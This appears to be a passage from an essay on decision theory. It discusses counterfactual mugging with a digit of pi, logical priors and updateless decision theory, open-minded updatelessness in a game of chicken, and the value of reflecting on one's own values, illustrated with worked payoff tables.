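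Evidence can be free to obtain and still take effort to think through. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two people who read the same evidence in the same order, each stopping once they are confident enough. Suppose the early evidence favours one side and the later evidence favours the other more strongly. The person who already leaned towards the first side may stop before reaching the later evidence, while the other reads on, and they end up with opposite views. Each has a good reason to stop, but it is the ordinary one of saving effort.

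### A mugging on a digit of pi

Thinking can also do harm in the way that seeing the coin does in counterfactual mugging. Nesov, who had posed that problem six months earlier, replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. Before she works out the digit, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 to her. Once she knows that the digit is 8, paying seems as pointless as it does after the coin has landed.

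Whether she should calculate the digit before deciding to commit depends on what the predictor imagines. If the digit is odd, he considers what she would have done had it been even. Nesov's predictor changes her calculation to match, so the agent he imagines works out the digit, gets an even number and refuses to pay. A different predictor might change only what he tells her and not her calculation. The agent he imagines would still find that the digit is odd, and would commit to paying because she knows the commitment will never cost her anything.

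| What she calculates in the case he imagines | Commits without calculating | Calculates first | Value of calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false answer | $4,950 | $0 | −$4,950 |
| The true answer | $4,950 | $5,000 | $50 |

With the second predictor, she gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and keeps her $100 if it is even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* finds a similar result for an idealized reasoner that already knows the digit. The reasoner pays only when the predictor's announcement conflicts with its own calculation, because the conflict shows that it is in the predictor's hypothetical scenario.

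We can say what an agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way, because it could have landed that way. There may be no answer to what the agent would have done if a fact of arithmetic had been different. A reader of Nesov's post asked whether she should also pay if the predictor's claim were about whether 0 is odd, and concluded that what someone would do "if 1 was even" depends on the details of the predictor's program. Nesov thought this case differs only in degree from one about a distant digit of pi. A predictor can change that digit cleanly because little else in a person's mind depends on it, while changing whether 1 is even would disturb nearly everything.

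Even the distant digit may be hard to isolate. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers two reasoners. One calculates pi in an ordinary way, and the other uses a disguised method that the predictor doesn't notice. When the predictor imagines a different digit, he alters the first reasoner's calculation but not the second's, so he decides that only the second would have paid and rewards only that one. The post calls this problem unfair because the predictor is rewarding a style of calculation. It suggests that such puzzles are more about controlling the predictor's program than about caring about impossible worlds.

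The trouble disappears if the predictor picks the digit's position at random. He can then ask what she would have done if he had picked the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and the problem is the same as with a coin.

### A prior over mathematics

An agent could try to be updateless about mathematics as well. After working out the digit, she would still rank policies as if it were equally likely to be odd or even, and so she would pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents the case for this. UDT is supposed to make commitments unnecessary, and she would have committed to paying before she worked out the digit. But she would then have to care about worlds in which arithmetic is different.

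*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar argument about a weak agent who writes the program for a stronger one. The weak agent can't calculate the digit, so it wants the strong one to pay, even if the strong one finds the answer as obvious as 1 = 1. But if someone offers a plain bet on the digit, the weak agent wants the strong one to calculate it and take the right side. The strong agent therefore needs a "logical prior" that it uses for some purposes but not others.

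A prior that is uncertain about mathematical facts is hard to define. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so someone can have a credence of ½ in a false statement about pi only because she hasn't calculated enough. Her prior then depends on when she stopped calculating. After a second's thought, she may not know whether a particular digit of pi is odd or even, but after a minute with a computer she will.

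Using the prior raises a further difficulty. To find the best policy, the agent has to add up expected utilities and predict how other people would respond, and each result is a mathematical fact she didn't know at the start. So she is already learning as she chooses a policy, and she may learn something she would have preferred not to know, such as that her rival in chicken is bound to dare. She can write instructions in advance for every way a coin might land, such as "pay if it lands heads", but she can't do the same for mathematics because she can't list what a later self who knows more of it will be able to prove.

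*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post by Demski, proposes a compromise based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy. This policy determines how the agent uses the results of a longer run. For a distant digit of pi, the short run gives about even odds, so the agent chooses the policy of paying the predictor but calculating the digit for any plain bet.

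This works only if the short run is the right length. If it is too short, the agent commits herself in ignorance, and if it is too long, she already knows the digit. The researchers who argued in 2024 that updateless agents would still race to commit had also built a model out of logical inductors, but it left open which facts the agent should update on. If she knew that only a quizmaster would ever ask her for the digit, she could calculate it during the quiz and then forget it. But people rarely know in advance what they will need a fact for.

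### Updating on calculations only

A simpler compromise is to update on everything one calculates but not on what one observes. A comment under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) recommends a version of this, in which the agent keeps her prior about physics but learns about logic. She still pays after the coin lands heads, and still takes one box when she sees that both are full. But if a digit of pi replaces the coin, she refuses to pay once she has calculated the digit.

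The rule is attractive because she never has to pretend not to know a result she has proved. But it doesn't remove every reason to avoid thinking. If she foresees Nesov's mugging, then working out the digit first gives her an expected loss of $4,950 by the credences she had before calculating, just as an ordinary updateful agent loses by seeing the coin. People who favour the rule accept this. They expect such muggings to be rare, and she could protect herself by committing beforehand.

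The boundary between calculation and observation is also unclear. Someone can work out a digit in her head, read it off a screen or look it up in a printed table. The rule could cover every fact that follows from mathematics alone, however she learned it, but many philosophers doubt that a sharp line separates such facts from the rest.

A more practical problem arises when an agent's rival in a game of Chicken is a computer program, because its action follows mathematically from its code and input. An agent who reads the code and updates on her calculations will swerve if she finds that the program will dare, so rivals again have a reason to commit early. That pressure would ease if everyone let their calculations guide them, but an agent who expected others to do so could profit by ignoring her own.

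### A rival she hadn't thought of

Macé and colleagues consider an agent whose prior leaves something out. In their example, she plays chicken against a predictor who moves first. He foresees how she will respond to each move and picks the move that is best for him. As before, she gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she yields to him, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to dare no matter what he does, he swerves.

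Now suppose that with probability p he is a different type, who dares no matter what. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", though he may have committed himself to daring because of some principle of fairness that she hasn't considered. If her policy is to dare, her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to yield when he dares, she gets −1 against either type, because the ordinary predictor will also dare if he expects her to yield. So she should yield if p is above 1/10.

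The new difficulty arises if she has never thought of the second type. She then plans to dare and is certain that he will swerve. When he dares instead, she can't update by conditionalization, because her prior gave this event a probability of zero. Seeing him dare makes her think of the second type for the first time.

She could be closed-minded and keep to her plan. That has obvious drawbacks and isn't always possible, since she might discover a rule of the game that forbids the act she had planned. An open-minded agent asks what her prior should have been if she had thought of the other type from the start, and follows the policy that is best by that revised prior.

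She is still updateless, because she doesn't go on to update the revised prior on what she has seen. If it gives p as 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and remains the better policy. She then crashes, although she can tell that an ordinary predictor would have swerved. If it gives p as 1/5, she yields:

| When he dares, she | Against an ordinary predictor | Against one who always dares | Average if p is 1/5 |
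|---|---|---|---|
| Dares anyway | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Yields | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An ordinary predictor can take advantage of this. He knows that if he dares, she will think of the other type and yield, so he dares, and she gets −1 from him instead of 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best move makes her aware of something new, and this leads her to a policy that, as she now sees it, does worse against him than her old one.

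They define two kinds of open-minded updatelessness. An "ex ante optimal" agent always follows the policy that is best by her revised prior. An "unexploitable" agent does the same unless it would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to her old policy. When p is 1/5, only yielding is ex ante optimal and only daring is unexploitable, so no rule for choosing between them can be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can draw her attention to something that makes conceding the best policy overall but a bad one in the cases where he brought it up.

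Occasional daring, which worked as a deterrent between the two drivers, makes the conflict rarer. If she dares just over 10% of the time after he dares, an ordinary predictor will swerve. Always yielding is then best only if p is above about 53%, and he can exploit her only above that point.

Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. An agent who had known about both types from the start would also have yielded, and the ordinary predictor would have dared against her too, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. Critics answer that rivals will now race to make each other aware of alarming possibilities, which is a commitment race in another form. Defenders reply that a rival gains only by making her aware of something she would have wanted to take into account anyway.

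Whether that is a good defence depends on how she sets the revised prior. If she treats the two types as equally likely because she has no reason to favour either, p becomes ½, and she concludes from a single surprising move that half of all predictors are immovable. A popular alternative, called reverse Bayesianism, requires her to keep the ratios between her old credences. For example, a bettor who thinks A is three times as likely as B to win should still think so after discovering that a third horse, C, is running. But if C tends to crowd A at the start, the discovery is a reason to change the ratio.

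Good's question doesn't have a clear answer here. By the revised prior, thinking of the second type was worth 1 to her when p is 1/5, since it raised her average from −2 to −1. By her original prior, it had no value, positive or negative, because that prior didn't include what she was about to discover, so she couldn't have decided in advance whether to pay to avoid it.

### When to stop trusting the prior

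*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an updateless agent needs something like open-mindedness even if nothing new ever occurs to her. To learn about an unfamiliar world, she has to begin with a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange possibilities. But because she is updateless, she never stops giving weight to them. Demski imagines a planet of lizards who reward people for being updateful, much like the second predictor who rewards people for refusing to pay the first. If her prior gives the lizards enough weight, she refuses muggings like Nesov's, even though she has lived on Earth all her life and has never encountered these lizards.

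Demski considers a remedy called Eventual Learning. The agent ranks policies by her prior updated on what she had observed up to some earlier date, which keeps moving forward. Suppose that date is always one year behind the present. If a predictor asks her for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, she pays for a year and then stops. If he tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying, because her updated prior never includes the result of the latest toss. Demski offers this rule mainly to show that an agent following UDT may never learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

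Demski also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor will come five times about the same coin, for the same stakes as before, and the agent starts with $500. Under UDT, she pays every time and has nothing left in the world where she pays. Under a bargain that maximizes the product of her final wealth in the two worlds, she pays twice. She ends up with $300 in the world where she pays and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million, compared with 6.1 million if she pays three times.

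The standard objection to updating is that any agent who updates has a reason to rewrite herself so that she no longer does. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent wouldn't also rewrite itself, and that one with a broad, ignorant prior probably would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) has since sketched the first such results, for several versions of UDT, on the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

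Demski's main argument is that people don't know which prior they ought to use. Suppose someone builds an AI to act on human beliefs, but has only narrowed these down to two candidate priors, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The designer would want the AI to find out which is right rather than give each half the weight forever. People are likewise still working out which prior they would endorse. This is a good reason for an agent to abandon a prior she no longer accepts, but it doesn't help her distinguish a surprise that reveals a bad prior from bad luck under a good one, as she would need to do when facing the bomb in the left box.

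### Refining one's own values

Reflection can also change what an agent wants. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this case. In their main example, a tree grower and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the grower realizes he wants the seeds and the baker realizes she wants the rind, so "divide the orange" turns out to include several different acts.

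Suppose an agent values an act at 10. She expects to discover two ways of doing it, one worth 14 and the other 6, and without reflection she would be equally likely to do either. If she reflects first, she can choose the better one and gain 4. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is positive whenever her present value for the act equals the average value she expects it to have after reflection and there is some chance that the two ways will differ in value. Good's theorem allows a gain of zero, because evidence may not change the agent's choice. Here she is dividing up the act she would have chosen, so any difference in value between the two ways lets her do better. If each round of reflection uses up a fixed amount of value and the gains keep shrinking, she should stop when the next gain would be smaller than that amount.

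The theorem measures her gain by her later values. Suppose a salesman will guide her reflection, and whichever version he praises will seem to her worth 14, and the other 6. Both of London and Mohseni's conditions hold. Yet if the two versions are equally good by her present values, she gains nothing she now cares about and should pay nothing for his help. To value the reflection now, she has to trust the process that will change her mind, like Ann with her coin flips.

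London and Mohseni extend the result to conflicts, where ordinary information can do harm. In their model of bargaining, reflection makes both sides better off on average if they may turn out to care about different things. The grower and the baker each get all of what they wanted instead of half. London and Mohseni also consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player discovers that she can perform one of her acts in two ways, the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium rises on average, as long as the changes to their payoffs might not exactly cancel out. In chess and poker, the rules ensure that these changes always cancel out. Because the result concerns the combined payoff, it doesn't guarantee that the player who did the thinking gains.

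Reflection turns out better for the grower than for the driver in the game of chicken because he discovers new options and can choose the one he likes best, while she discovers a new kind of rival and can't choose which kind she is facing.
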